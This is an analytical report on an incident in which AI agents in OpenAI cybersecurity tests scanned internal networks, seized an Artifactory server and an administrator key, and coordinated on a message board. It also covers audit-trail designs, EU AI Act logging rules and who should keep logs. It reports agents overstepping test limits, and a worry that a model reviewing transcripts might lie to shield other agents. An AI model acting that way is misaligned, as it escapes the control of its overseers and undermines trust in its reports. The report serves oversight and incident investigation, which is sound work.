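Better storage would not have made OpenAI react sooner to the records it already had. On 27 June, a tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and noticed the message board, but the person on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before its incident response leaders understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

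The amount of data was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The researchers found mistakes in its analysis and admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied to protect other agents. At Hugging Face, commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

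### Proposals for agent audit trails

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 would give investigators better records of agents. *AgentSight* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that records an agent's exchanges with its model and matches them with the system calls that follow. The tool works from the operating system's kernel, outside the agent's program, and adds less than 3% overhead. It does not make the records tamper-evident by itself, and an agent with root access on the same machine could interfere with it, so operators would need to run the agent in a separate virtual machine or send the records to another machine quickly.

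*Agent Flight Recorder* publishes a log's root on a blockchain, which makes later changes to the log detectable, but it cannot capture actions that the agent's software left out. Large groups of agents also need a recorder that does not lose records when many agents write at once.

The cryptography should add very little overhead to logging tool calls, because agents make them slowly by a computer's standards. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered averaged one every 22 seconds. Even with LogFAS public signatures, which take 1.2 milliseconds each on a 2012 processor, signing the whole attack would have taken about 21 seconds of computing. At 850 bytes per record, the log would have been 15 megabytes. Recording every system call in every agent's machine would take far more computing and storage.

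The agents themselves needed authentic records. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents that had published keys. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not which agent held the key. An operator can link keys to agents by issuing each agent's key through the identity service.

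None of these proposals was used in the July investigation, which relied on ordinary platform logs and stored transcripts. OpenAI has since promised more sensors on its machines, consistent records of identity and network activity, and monitoring of reasoning wherever its models use tools. Its published plan does not mention tamper-evident storage.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people from their faces.

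Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

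These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. A provider could comply with the articles as written while keeping its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit. Article 15 requires suitable cybersecurity, which a regulator or standards body might interpret to include protecting the logs, but the article does not mention logs. The six-month minimum is also short for investigating a patient intruder, since the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for an average of 393 days.

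The Act would probably not have required logs of the main model in the July attack. It exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release this model. The Act also classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for, so an agent that writes software is not high-risk just because it is an agent.

### Choosing who keeps the logs

| Keeper | Advantages | Disadvantages |
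|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the data and the people who understand it | May be the suspect, and decides what outsiders can see |
| Outside auditor | Holds a copy that the developer cannot rewrite | May depend on the developer for access or income |
| Public authority | Can have legal power to demand records and publish findings | May lack expertise, and would make an attractive target if it held many companies' logs |

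In July, OpenAI kept the logs and invited outsiders to read them. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the later attacks on its own infrastructure. It also chose the first 285 or so transcripts, and supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search only after the investigators pointed out the limitations. In their report, Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but say that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

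OpenAI (2026) also says in its disclosure of the incident that it worked with CrowdStrike and others to validate its understanding of what the models had done. OpenAI hired these advisers, so although they can find its mistakes, they are not independent keepers of the evidence.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Some critics would go further and give investigators powers like those of an air-accident board. Of the three keepers, only a public authority could use such powers without the developer's consent.

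The strongest objection to having an outside party keep the logs is privacy. The logs of a deployed model contain users' questions, which may include medical details or a company's source code. Copying the logs to an auditor or a government would create another place they could leak from, and users might reasonably fear surveillance. Developers add that transcripts expose trade secrets, such as how they train a model and how much computing power they give it.

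These are good reasons not to hand over the contents routinely, but they do not justify leaving every record solely with the developer. The developer can keep the contents and send an outsider only hash commitments with random values mixed in. After an incident, an auditor or authority could demand the relevant records and check them against the commitments. Developers can also give a few investigators access while protecting trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI then limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning and had them paraphrase the rest. They report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

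The developer could still omit a record before committing to the log, so the outsider should also receive commitments from separate sources, such as the cloud provider's identity service. A legal right to demand the records' contents seems better than a government archive of everyone's conversations.

OpenAI could have done this in July by sending an outsider one 32-byte root per hour for a log of every message. From the board's first evening until 20 July, the roots would have totalled only about 9 kilobytes. The investigators could then have used them to check whether anyone had altered or deleted the earlier messages after agents obtained the administrator key on 13 July.
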